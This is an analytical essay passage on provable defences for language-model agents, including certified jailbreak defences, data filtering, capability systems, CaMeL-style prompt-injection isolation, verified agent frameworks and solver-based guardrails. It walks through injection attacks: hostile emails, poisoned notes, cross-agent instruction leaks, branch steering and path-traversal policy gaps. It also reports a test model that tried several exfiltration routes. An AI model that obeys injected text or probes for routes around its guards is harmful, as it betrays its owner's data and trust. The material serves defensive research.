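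Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, have a model judge random fragments of a prompt and take a majority vote. Suppose the user's part of the prompt has N tokens, each fragment keeps k of them, and an attacker has changed r. The probability that a fragment contains no changed token is

P₀ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. At worst, the attacker reverses the verdict on every other fragment. The majority is therefore safe if its share of the vote exceeds the minority's by more than 2 − 2P₀.

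Cheng and colleagues require the margin to exceed 1 − 2P₀, which is too weak a condition. For example, if an attacker changes one token of a three-token prompt judged from two-token fragments, P₀ is 1/3. A unanimous verdict has a margin of 1, which exceeds 1 − 2/3, so their condition certifies it. But the changed token is in two of the three fragments, which is enough to reverse the majority. With the corrected condition, the verdict on a 100-token prompt judged from 10-token fragments can tolerate at most six changed tokens, and only if about 98% of the fragments get the same verdict. Cheng and colleagues also promise a "deterministic certificate" in their abstract, but the method relies on random samples and holds at a chosen confidence level. They measured their best-known result, a fall in successful attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, so it doesn't depend on the certificate.

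### Rounding errors

A certificate can also fail even when its mathematics is right, because the proof treats the model's numbers as exact and computers round them. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216 because the format can't represent 16,777,217. Suppose a classifier refuses a request when (x + 1) − x is above zero. In exact arithmetic the value is always 1, so a verifier would correctly prove that the classifier refuses every request. In 32-bit arithmetic, the value is 0 when x is 16,777,216, and the request goes through.

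Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that floating point error can invalidate robustness guarantees for ordinary networks. They took image classifiers that a verifier had declared robust around certain images and found inputs inside the supposedly safe region that changed the label. The verifier's method would have been sound in exact arithmetic. They also built a network designed to make a second kind of verifier give wrong results.

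Randomised smoothing has the same weakness. In 2022 Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein showed the standard procedure certifying a radius of 1.26 although an input at a distance of 0.8 changed the answer. They also described a corrected procedure that runs at almost the same speed, so developers can close this gap. Language models often use less precise numbers than these image classifiers did. In bfloat16, a popular 16-bit format, even 256 + 1 comes out as 256. A certificate for a language model should therefore state which number format and software it covers, as the seL4 kernel proofs apply to named versions.

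### Leaving the knowledge out

Some readers of the Slashdot story thought the obvious way to stop a model from explaining how to make something was to keep the instructions out of its training data. The model would then be unable to answer instead of refusing to, and an attacker can't extract instructions the model never learned. Other readers objected that a model might work out the missing facts from general chemistry.

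Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They used unfiltered text for some models and removed documents relevant to biological weapons for others. The filter flagged documents containing terms from a list, and in one version a trained classifier then selected which of those to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

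The filtered models did little better than chance on multiple-choice questions about the removed subject, and about as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated tests. The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, as anyone who downloaded such a model could. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. This was more than ten times better than existing protections that developers add after training.

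For models that anyone can download and modify, these results make a much stronger case than refusal training does, but they don't show that the harmful answer is impossible. The filter can miss documents, a model that scores near chance on a test may still have some knowledge, and resistance to further training has been measured only up to a certain amount of training.

The claim also stops being true when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could read, summarise and reason about relevant passages placed in the prompt, even though they had never learned the facts. Guaranteeing that a model lacks the ability would require keeping the missing facts out of every prompt, which is difficult for a chatbot that accepts documents and harder for one that can search the web by itself.

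Filtering training data can also only help prevent harms that require specialist knowledge. To draft a threat, the inbox assistant needs only ordinary words and some idea of what frightens people, and it would be hard to remove those from the training data without also making the assistant unable to write ordinary letters.

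## Limiting what an agent is able to do with capabilities

A developer can't remove the words for a threat from a useful model, but can limit what those words can cause. Operating system designers have worked on a similar problem since the 1960s, because computers often run untrusted programs. Several of the strongest defences against prompt injection use their methods and have some of the same gaps.

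### Access lists and capabilities

An operating system needs a record of which programs may use which resources:

| | Mailbox | Calendar | Bank statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail program | Read, send | None | None |
| Calendar program | None | Read, write | None |
| Backup program | Read | Read | Read |

An access list is one column of this table, stored with the resource. When the backup program tries to open the calendar, the system checks whether the program is on the calendar's list. A capability system stores the rows instead. Each program holds capabilities for the resources it may use and can't reach anything else. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the term in 1966, and *Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004) gives the classical definition of a capability as an object's name paired with access rights. The kernel keeps capabilities where programs can't edit them, so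 they can't forge one.

Access lists and capabilities can each record the whole table, but programs make their requests differently. With access lists, a program supplies a file's name as text, and the system decides whether the program may open it. With capabilities, the program presents a capability, which both identifies the file and grants the right to use it.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

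*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a file there, so the company gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

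1. A user runs the compiler and gives BILL as the file for debugging output.
2. The compiler passes that name to the operating system and asks to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system checks whether the compiler may write in SYSX, and it may.
4. The compiler writes the debugging output over the billing records.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy. It had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and no way to specify which one to use. The obvious fixes don't work well. A check for the name BILL would miss other sensitive files, and a ban on all of SYSX would block users who were allowed to write there. Tymshare added a way for a program to switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

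In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. The user has no capability for BILL and so can't give one to the compiler, even if they know the file's name.

### Disputes about what capabilities can do

Many computer scientists thought that access lists and capabilities were equivalent, or that capabilities had serious defects. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argued against three such beliefs in *Capability Myths Demolished*.

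Access lists and capabilities look equivalent only in the table, which leaves out how programs name resources and how rights change. In practice, access lists give rights to user accounts, so every program a person runs can usually do whatever that person can. Capability systems can give each running program its own small set of rights. Miller and colleagues introduce the term "ambient authority" for rights that a program exercises without selecting them, such as the compiler's permission to write in SYSX.

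In the systems Miller and colleagues defend, Alice can give Bob a capability only if she already holds a capability for communicating with Bob. This restriction answers another criticism, that capabilities can't be contained because anyone who holds one can pass it on. Earl Boebert published a cleverer objection in 1984. A program with low clearance copies its capability for writing to a low-security file into that file. A program with high clearance, which is allowed to read the file, gets the capability from it and uses it to write secrets there. The attack works only if programs can copy capabilities as ordinary data, which most capability systems prevent.

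The remaining belief, that nobody can withdraw a capability after giving it away, is literally true, but Alice can still arrange to end Bob's access later. She gives him a capability for a forwarder, a small program that passes his messages on to the resource, and turns the forwarder off when she wants his access to end.

Boebert's objection holds where a capability is just a string of characters, as Miller and colleagues accept. AI agents commonly use capabilities of this kind, for example an access token for a mail provider. If the model can read the token, a stranger may get it to include the token in a message. An ordinary program outside the model should therefore hold the token and never show it to the model.

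### Lampson's confinement problem

A program can also leak information that it is allowed to read. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asks how a customer who runs a service written by somebody else can stop it from passing the customer's data to the service's owner. The service might save the data in a file the owner can read, send the owner a message, or encode a few bits in the bill, which the owner has to see.

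Some leaks use no message. Suppose the operating system refuses to let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. To send a 1, the service opens the file for reading, and to send a 0, it leaves the file closed. The owner's program then tries to open the same file for writing, and takes a refusal as 1 and success as 0. Two more files, used as clocks, keep the programs in step, so the service can send any amount of data without writing anything.

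A service can also compute heavily to send a 1 and pause to send a 0, while another program measures how fast the machine is running. Lampson calls paths like this covert channels, because nobody intended them to carry information. The signal may be faint, but repetition and error-correcting codes can make it reliable.

Lampson's main rule is that a confined program may call another program only if that program is also confined or the customer trusts it. The operating system can block covert channels by adding delays or pointless disk activity, though this may be inefficient, and a customer who can tolerate some leakage can limit its rate instead. Lampson doubts that anyone can rigorously list every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, so a proof of confinement covers only the channels in its model.

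### What the EROS proof covered

In 2000 Jonathan Shapiro and Samuel Weber published a proof of confinement for capability systems such as EROS, an operating system Shapiro had developed. Before EROS starts an untrusted program, a component called the constructor examines the program's initial capabilities. The program passes if each capability either gives it no way to affect anything outside itself or has the customer's approval.

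Read-only access to a folder must also limit what a program can do with the capabilities it finds there. If the program could take out a capability for writing to a file, it would no longer be harmless. EROS therefore makes any capability that a program obtains through read-only access read-only too. Shapiro and Weber proved, for a mathematical model of such systems, that a program that passes the check can never gain the authority to change anything outside, except through the channels the customer approved. The result holds whatever the program's code does.

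The proof left out covert channels, and it covered a model of EROS without showing that the code matched. Shapiro (2005) added in a mailing-list message, *Re: confinement with endogenous verification*, that the team had checked the code against the model with a model checker, but that bugs were still possible. In another message in the same exchange, quoted by Brunswick (2005), Shapiro conceded that covert channels make it impossible to confine data absolutely. Authority can be confined, because a covert signal sent through the machine's load can't carry a capability. A program might still use its own capabilities on an outsider's behalf, but only until someone stops the program.

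Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone, in *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, gave a machine-checked proof of a similar result for a model of the seL4 kernel. In their example, two groups of programs can send each other data, but no sequence of operations gives either group rights over the other's memory. They also left out covert channels and doubted that anyone could prevent all timing channels on ordinary hardware.

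### Why an agent that reads hostile mail is a confused deputy

Shapiro asked readers of the mailing list what it would be worth to run an email agent containing a hostile stranger's code and "never have to worry" about what it did to their system. Confinement could provide that assurance for an agent that doesn't need to affect anything outside itself. The inbox assistant is harder to protect, because its owner wants it to open files and send mail.

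Suppose the assistant can do both, and the owner asks for a summary of today's messages. One message contains an instruction to forward the latest bank statement to a stranger's address. The model writes a request to send the statement. The mail provider checks the token, finds that it belongs to the owner, and sends the message. As with the compiler, a program used its authority on a file chosen by someone who lacked that authority.

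Narrower permissions help. If the owner asks for a summary of today's messages, the software could give the model access to only those messages, so the stranger's instruction would not affect the bank statement. But if the owner asks the assistant to answer the messages, it needs to read and send in the same task.

Capabilities alone don't solve this, because a program also has to keep track of what each one is for. Hardy's compiler could do so easily, since one piece of its code wrote statistics and another wrote debugging output. In an ordinary agent, a single model both reads text from strangers and chooses which capability to use. Developers therefore have to divide the agent so that the part that reads strangers' text doesn't choose the actions.

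### CaMeL on a request to send a document

Simon Willison proposed such a division in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) develops the idea into a system called CaMeL. Willison explains the design and the flaw it fixes in his earlier proposal in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

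Their example works well for the inbox assistant. The owner asks it to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and mentions that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model sees only this request and the descriptions of its tools. It writes a program along these lines in a restricted form of Python:

```python
notes = find_meeting_notes()
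address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes)
title = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

Ordinary software called an interpreter then runs these lines in order. It passes the notes to the quarantined model, which returns an address and a title. The privileged model never receives the notes or anything derived from them, so no text in the notes can add a sixth line to the program.

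This doesn't yet make the request safe, because the flaw in the earlier proposal remains. Someone who can edit the notes might add an instruction to give a different address for Bob. The quarantined model may follow the instruction and return the attacker's address, and the unchanged program would then send the attacker the document.

CaMeL's answer is to label every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions:

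| Value | Origin | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | Shared notes file | Owner and Bob |
| `address` | Quarantined model, from the notes | Owner and Bob |
| `title` | Quarantined model, from the notes | Owner and Bob |
| `document` | Owner's files, chosen by `title` | Owner only |

(Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels capabilities, although they are records attached to data and not tokens that a program presents to gain access.)

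Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, a short piece of ordinary code. The policy for sending mail might allow a message if the owner typed the address, or if the recipient is already allowed to read everything in it. Here the address came from the notes, and only the owner is allowed to read the document, so the interpreter stops and asks the owner. The interpreter is in effect a reference monitor that also tracks where data came from.

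The labels record where data came from, not whether it is accurate. Bob's real address would also have come from the notes, so the owner would see the same question even without an attack. The system is then guaranteed not to send the document to a stranger only if the owner checks the address.

The trusted base includes the interpreter, the policies, the labels on tool results, and the owner's request. If the owner pastes a stranger's email into that request, the privileged model will read it as an instruction from the owner.

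### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks, such as rescheduling a meeting or paying a bill, and injected instructions meant to make an agent do something else. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. In the median case, CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

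According to *ToolFence* (2026), which describes a competing defence, CaMeL is also significantly slower on AgentDojo than defences that filter text or adjust the prompt, because the programs it writes are usually longer than ordinary tool requests.

Most of the lost usefulness comes from planning before any data arrives. The privileged model has to write code for a tool's result without seeing that result, so it needs an exact description of the format. It also can't carry out "do whatever Anna's email asks", because the right actions depend on text it isn't allowed to read. Better models can write better programs, but letting the email's text determine the actions would bring back the weakness that CaMeL removes.

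### What CaMeL leaves out

Debenedetti and colleagues write that prompt injection is not fully solved, and they exclude several kinds of harm.

An attacker can still mislead the owner with text, for example by hiding an instruction that makes a summary leave out a deadline. The quarantined model writes the summary and the program displays it, so no tool violates the policy.

Side channels also remain. Suppose a program fetches a web page once for every message from the owner's clinic. The site's operator can count the visits and learn how many messages there were, even though no request contains any medical information. An error can also leak a fact if it stops the program before an expected visit. In CaMeL's stricter mode, anything computed inside a loop or conditional inherits the restrictions on the data that controls that loop or conditional. This mode blocks more leaks but also more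 legitimate tasks, and it doesn't prevent leaks through timing.

A policy can be wrong too. Willison's simple example policy lets the assistant send email only to trusted recipients. If Bob is a trusted recipient and can edit the notes, he could get the quarantined model to return the title of the owner's list of passwords, and the policy would let the program send him the list. A policy that also checked who may read the attachment would stop this. Somebody has to notice such gaps and update the rules as tools change, and Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits he has trouble with such policies.

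When a policy sends doubtful cases to the owner for approval, the owner may start approving everything. Willison mentions that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. If an assistant asks forty times a day, an attacker has many chances to catch the owner at a bad moment.

### Information-flow control without a fixed plan

CaMeL is a form of information-flow control, which labels data by origin and secrecy and blocks uses that the labels forbid. FIDES, which Manuel Costa, Boris Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft described in 2025, uses labels without requiring a complete program in advance. (*CARI* (2026) groups it with Prompt Flow Integrity, another system that attaches security labels to an agent's data.)

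The model in FIDES chooses one tool call at a time, as most agents do, and the software keeps a label on everything the model has read so far. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software can store it in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a second model answer a narrow question about it, such as a yes-or-no question. If the model opens the variable and reads the text, the label on what it has read changes to untrusted, and the policy blocks any action that requires a decision based on trusted data.

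This resembles Schneider's monitor that forbids sending after reading, but it is much less restrictive. An assistant can file and count a stranger's message and still send mail afterwards, as long as the model hasn't read the text. FIDES can also adapt more easily than CaMeL, because its model can try another folder if a search finds nothing, whereas CaMeL's program must already contain that step. But when a task depends on the full text of a stranger's message, both systems have to refuse, ask the owner, or give up the guarantee.

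### Designs for narrower jobs

Many products don't need an agent that can do anything. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected six ways to build agents for particular jobs. All of them follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action. Two of the six are Willison's pair of models and the approach of writing a program first, as CaMeL does. The others are simpler:

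- **Action selector.** The model turns a request into one action from a fixed list and never sees the result. A customer-service assistant might choose between showing an order and opening the returns page.
- **Plan, then execute.** The model lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. If the owner asks it to email today's calendar to a manager, a hostile calendar entry can change what the email contains but not who receives it.
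- **Map-reduce.** A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and another step combines the answers. One hostile CV can lie about its own applicant but can't alter the verdict on anyone else's.
- **Context minimisation.** The software deletes text the model no longer needs. After turning a customer's question into a database search, it can remove the question before the model writes a reply, so instructions hidden in the question can't affect the wording.

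Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They advise building each agent for a specific job and accepting the limits, which seems right for something like customer service. This advice is less useful to the owner of the inbox assistant, who wants one product to handle whatever arrives.

### When one protected agent instructs another

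Developers increasingly divide work among several agents, with one agent giving tasks to others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) showed that CaMeL's guarantee can fail in such a system even when CaMeL protects every agent.

They built a system in which a coordinating agent could call a database agent and a notification agent, and asked the coordinator to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the details to another address. The database agent and the coordinator both treated this text as untrusted, and it didn't change their programs. But the coordinator's program sent the notification agent the request "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", followed by the summary, which included the hidden instruction. The notification agent treated whatever the coordinator sent as its user's instructions,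 so its privileged model read the hidden instruction and wrote a program that messaged Julie and emailed the attacker.

The experiment used no policies on tool calls, but a rule allowing only addresses supplied by the user might not have helped, because the notification agent received the attacker's address as part of its user's request.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the same problem can arise in any system of two or more agents arranged this way, provided that at least one tool returns untrusted data and a user can ask any agent to pass one tool's result to another tool or agent. If the agent with the untrusted tool has another agent below it, some request will make it put the tool's result into that agent's instructions. If it has an agent above it, that agent can receive the result and include it in the next instruction it sends back. Either way, some request lets untrusted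 data determine part of an agent's plan, though many ordinary requests never would.

Their repair, multi-CaMeL, lets agents communicate through two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's result. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's program can use but its privileged model can't see. The data keeps its labels, so policies can still apply to it after it reaches the receiving agent.

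They tested five models on a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, with 949 attacks per model:

| Defence | Average attack success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 36.1% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The zeros are weak evidence by themselves. One of the models, GPT-5.5, also had a rate of zero with no defence, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed against it. The reason to believe the guarantee is the rule about instructions, which doesn't depend on the attacks in the benchmark.

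Usefulness fell more here than in the original AgentDojo results. On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two. This kind of protection may reduce usefulness less as models improve, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

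Even multi-CaMeL leaves attackers some influence over what an agent does. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to accept a meeting if the clinic has cancelled Friday's appointment, and to decline it otherwise. An attacker who forges an email from the clinic can then choose which reply the assistant sends. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and it doesn't violate the guarantee because both replies were already in the program.

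### Checking plans and permissions before the agent reads anything

CaMeL's policies check each tool call just before it happens. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) check the whole program before it runs. One of their examples is a security team whose rules require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program lacks an approval step, CaMeL might detect this only at the end of a long and expensive investigation.

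CaMeLoT turns the program into a small finite-state model, and a model checker examines every path through it. If some path reaches the disconnection without approval, the checker returns that path, and the privileged model can use it to correct the program before any tool runs. CaMeLoT can also check some liveness properties, such as a rule that the agent must eventually close every ticket it opens. Schneider's result about monitors doesn't rule this out, because CaMeLoT analyzes the program's text. The check covers only the actions the program attempts, so a ticket could still stay open if the ticketing service fails.

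The model allows each loop to repeat any number of times, so the checker may reject a safe program. Developers can use a language model to translate rules from English into logic, but if it mistranslates a rule, the checker would correctly test the program against the wrong one.

*Authority Is Not a String*, a 2026 paper about coding agents, returns to Hardy's original idea. Its system, CapScope, gives the agent capabilities from a trusted policy before the agent reads any untrusted content, and checks them at each action. A hostile comment in a code file can't widen those permissions, but it may still lead the agent to misuse them, for instance by deleting a file it has permission to edit. CapScope also doesn't try to guarantee confidentiality.

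### The strongest claim each design supports

None of these designs makes prompt injection itself impossible, because a model that reads a stranger's text may still follow it. They limit what can happen as a result. If the software enforces the design correctly and the stated policies cover every tool, a developer could honestly make these claims:

| Design | Strongest honest sentence about prompt injection | Main loss of usefulness |
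|---|---|---|
| Action selector | "Text returned by an action can't cause another action." | The model can't use what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | "Text the agent reads can't add a tool call to its plan, but it can change what a call contains." | The agent can't change its plan |
| Map-reduce | "A hostile document can affect only the answer about that document." | Documents can't inform one another |
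| Context minimisation | "Text the software has deleted can't directly affect the model's later replies." | The model loses context it might need |
| FIDES | "Untrusted text can't influence a protected action, except through narrow answers the policy accepts." | Reading the full text blocks protected actions |
| CaMeL, one agent | "Text from untrusted tools can't add an action to the plan or cause a tool call the policy forbids." | The agent can't take on tasks set by the data |
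| Multi-CaMeL | "The same holds when agents instruct one another, although untrusted text can choose between planned actions." | A little more than with CaMeL |
| CaMeLoT | "No plan runs if the checker finds a path that breaks one of the stated rules." | The checker rejects some safe plans |
| CapScope | "Text the agent reads can't give it permissions that the policy withheld." | The agent can't gain a permission it turns out to need |

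## Proving what an agent's actions can do

The claims in that table all depend on ordinary software working correctly. CaMeL's interpreter, for instance, has to check every tool call against its policies, and a bug could let a forbidden call through. A developer can test the software around a model, or prove it correct as the seL4 team did with its kernel.

In May 2026 Moon and Varshney published such a proof for an agent framework, the program that repeatedly prompts a model for the next action and carries it out. They call the method containment verification. Its guarantee doesn't depend on the model's training or capability.

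### The model as a source of arbitrary actions

The framework's programmer defines a data type called Action, which lists every action the model can request, such as reading a file at a given path or calling a named tool. One piece of code turns the model's text into a value of this type. The rest of the framework determines how that value is handled.

Moon and Varshney wrote their proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny lets a programmer declare a procedure without writing its body. The verifier then has no information about the returned value except its type, so it accepts a claim about the rest of the program only if the claim holds for every value of that type. Moon and Varshney declare the model this way, so their proof holds whether the model is honest, confused or under a stranger's control. It also holds if the model's text is misread, as long as the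 result is an Action, because the proof covers every possible Action.

In the framework, a boundary event is an effect on the outside world. A policy, written Π(s, a, e, s′), determines whether a step is acceptable, given the state before it (s), the requested action (a), the event (e) and the state afterwards (s′). If the framework refuses the action, e is a no-effect event. Suppose the agent may read only files in `/workspace`. A request for `/workspace/notes.txt` leads to a read event, while a request for `/home/owner/taxes.pdf` is refused and leads to a no-effect event. Both steps satisfy the policy.

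### The theorem

The theorem concerns two descriptions of the framework. M is a simple abstract model, and I is a detailed one that is much closer to the code. Both accept the same actions, and each has its own version of the policy. There are two premises:

1. **Safety of the abstract model.** For every possible sequence of actions, every step of M satisfies M's policy.
2. **Refinement.** M and I start in matching states. From matching states, any step of I has a counterpart in M with the same action, a matching event and a matching state afterwards. If the step of M satisfies its policy, so does the step of I.

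The conclusion is that every step of I satisfies I's policy, whatever chooses the actions.

The proof starts with any run of I. The starting states of I and M match, so by the refinement premise, M has a step with the same first action, after which the states match again. Repeating this builds a run of M with exactly the actions the model chose. The safety premise covers every sequence of actions, so every step of M's run satisfies its policy. By refinement, every step of I's run does too.

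The argument is short because its two premises contain most of what has to be proved, and Dafny checks both. Applying the conclusion to a real agent also requires assuming that every effect the agent can have appears in I as an event. This is Anderson's first requirement for a reference monitor, that nothing can bypass it. Moon and Varshney make the same assumption, but they prove that the decision logic is correct, which Bhattarai and Vu assumed.

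### PocketFlow

The verified framework, PocketFlow, is only about 100 lines long. It represents an agent's work as a graph of steps, and the action chosen at each step determines the next step. The verified version has four types of action and three rules: the agent may read files only in its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps.

Moon and Varshney tried the method on two test programs, one that reads files and one that searches a document collection before answering. In four runs, Dafny accepted every proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph. Claude models wrote the specifications and the proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. The seL4 proof took people years, but the kernel is a far harder program, so the comparison makes the PocketFlow result look better than it is. The frameworks most developers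 use, such as LangChain, have many more types of action and more complicated rules for choosing the next step. Moon and Varshney leave those to future work.

After verifying the program, Dafny translates it into Python. The developer has to trust that translation, the Python software that runs the result, and everything that software runs on.

### Three ways to fail

According to Moon and Varshney, a system built this way can fail for three reasons. The refinement proof may be wrong, in which case Dafny rejects it before anyone uses the system. Some real effect may bypass the list of actions, for example because a plug-in opens its own network connection. Or the policy may not express what the developer meant. Dafny can't detect either of the last two problems.

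A policy can easily go wrong. Their own rule about files requires each path to start with the name of the workspace folder. On most computers, `..` in a path means "go up one folder", so `/workspace/../home/owner/taxes.pdf` starts with the right name but leads to the tax return. Unless other code resolves such paths first, the agent could read the file and the theorem would still be true.

Moon and Varshney found another weak policy in their own results. They worried that a model with access to the framework's code would write a specification that merely described the code, including its bugs. So in one mode, the step that writes the safety rules has no access to the code, and they compared this with a mode in which it does. In both modes, each specification had to pass three checks before the final proof. Dafny had to parse it and then reject two sabotaged versions of the proof, one without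 its main invariant and one with a deliberate modelling error.

The document-searching program is allowed to read only documents on an approved list, but the template for specifications had a place only for files and tools. When the model couldn't see the code, it treated reading a document as a tool call, so the rule about approved tools also worked as a rule about approved documents. When it could see the code, it followed the code more literally and didn't treat reading a document as a tool call. The recorded list of tool calls therefore stayed empty, and it was true that every tool call was on the approved list, however many unapproved documents the agent read.

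That vacuous rule passed all three checks, because the sabotaged versions tested a different part of the proof. Moon and Varshney suggest also checking that each list a rule refers to can have at least one entry in some run, which would have caught this case. This check wouldn't catch the problem with `..`, where the rule excludes some paths but not enough of them.

### One command that undoes the proof

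The guarantee weakens as the approved actions get broader. Many coding agents have a tool that runs any command the model types, and much of their usefulness comes from it. If that tool is on the approved list, a command that deletes every file in a project is an approved tool call, and so is one that uploads them to a stranger. Moon and Varshney accept that a general command of this kind defeats the guarantee, because the decisions that matter are then made inside the command, which the proof doesn't cover.

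Developers usually run such agents in a sandbox, which uses operating system features to confine a program. Moon and Varshney still recommend one, to limit the damage from bugs below the framework. But they point out that people have tested ordinary sandboxes without proving them correct, and cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that researchers disclosed in April 2026. For nearly a decade, it had allowed a program with few rights to take full control of a machine. An agent that can run arbitrary commands might exploit the next such flaw, which would be much harder for an agent limited to four types of action.

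Scripts cause a milder version of the same problem. Agents increasingly load "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts (small programs) for particular jobs, and a request to run a script doesn't show what the script will do. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, also treats the model as an adversary, and adds an analysis that reads each script without running it and lists every effect it could have. A script passes only if the skill declares all of those effects. A separate check covers every short sequence of requests. With ten declared permissions, one symbol for anything undeclared and eight requests, there are 11^8 sequences, or about 214 million, few enough for a computer to check them all.

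Like Fatmi's action-checking layer, containment verification leaves meaning out of scope, and Moon and Varshney expressly exclude truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation.

### Checking each action with a logic solver

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, check actions one at a time while the agent runs. Their framework is called executable Proof-Constrained Action, or ePCA, and it works like this:

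1. The model fills in a fixed form, such as "transfer, amount 200".
2. Ordinary code translates the form into logical statements. It ignores any argument the model offers for why the action is safe.
3. A solver looks for a way to make those statements, the current state and the safety rules all true together.
4. If there is one, the action goes ahead. If they contradict one another, the software blocks it.

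In the main test of ePCA, an agent with a privilege level of 1 may transfer up to 500 a day, and changing that limit requires a level of at least 10. An attacker who wants to move 600 might have the agent make three transfers of 200, each of which is under the limit by itself. ePCA keeps a running total, so the third transfer would require 600 to be at most 500, and the solver finds the contradiction. If the agent tries to raise the limit first, its privilege level contradicts the rule for changing it.

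Wu and colleagues prove that the safety rules are an invariant, since each step either leads to another state that obeys them or changes nothing because the software blocked the action. The software refuses requests that break a rule, and it would work just as well on a model that didn't understand why. This mechanism is simpler than their description of it, which mentions Gödel and Turing and presents the agent as trapped in a logical paradox.

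### What zero successful attacks means here

Across five models, ePCA blocked every attack on the transfer system and no legitimate requests. A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid runs. A filter that checked each request in isolation from the others was right half the time for four of the five models. A language model acting as judge was right between 43% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average, not counting the time the agent's model takes to write its request, and the judge took about 15 seconds.

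In a second test, Wu and colleagues told the model Kimi K2.5 to get confidential data out of a company's internal network without approval. It read the database in the sixth of twelve rounds. From then on, a rule barred that session from the public internet. The model tried other routes, then gave up, calling its position a "catch-22". The rule is close to Schneider's two-state monitor, which blocks sending after reading, so this case hardly needed a logic solver.

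Every attack in these tests tried to break the written rules, and none succeeded, as the proof implies. The tests therefore mainly show that the prototype's code works in these scenarios. They include no attack that obeys the rules and still does harm. Wu and colleagues describe the experiments as illustrations of the mechanism, not statistical measurements of security.

### Translating intentions without loss

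The proof assumes that the logical statements faithfully represent what the action will do, which Wu and colleagues call structured intent fidelity. They word this more strongly in their abstract, where agents "losslessly formalize their intentions".

A model's intentions matter less than this wording suggests. If the model says it is paying a supplier while trying to empty the account, the lie does no harm as long as the software checks the form and then does exactly what the form says. Only the translation from the form to its real effects has to be lossless. If attaching a file to a support ticket also emails the file to the customer, but the logic mentions only the ticket, the solver will approve the action without checking the email.

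Even the transfer example has a possible gap of this kind. Its rules add each amount to the running total, and the proof depends on that total never falling, but no written rule requires an amount to be positive. If the form accepted −400, the agent could lower the recorded total and then transfer another 400. The real prototype may well reject negative amounts when it reads the form, but someone would have had to think of that check, even in a system with only two kinds of action and two rules.

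Omissions are especially risky because ePCA allows an action if the solver finds it consistent with the rules, so a missing fact can let a forbidden action through. Suppose a rule forbids sending confidential files outside the company, and the agent asks to send one to Bob. If the system has no record of where Bob works, the request is consistent with the rule, because Bob might work for the company. The file goes out even if he works for a competitor. It would be safer to allow an action only if the solver proves that it can't break the rule. The two checks give the same answer when the form and the recorded state settle every relevant fact, as they do for the transfers.

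Wu and colleagues keep the set of actions small so that people can check every translation by hand. They concede that checking gets harder as agents gain more freedom, and that handing the translation to another model would bring back the uncertainty they set out to remove. They recommend using the method for a short list of rights that must never be violated, which seems about right.

### A permitted action that spoils the vaccines

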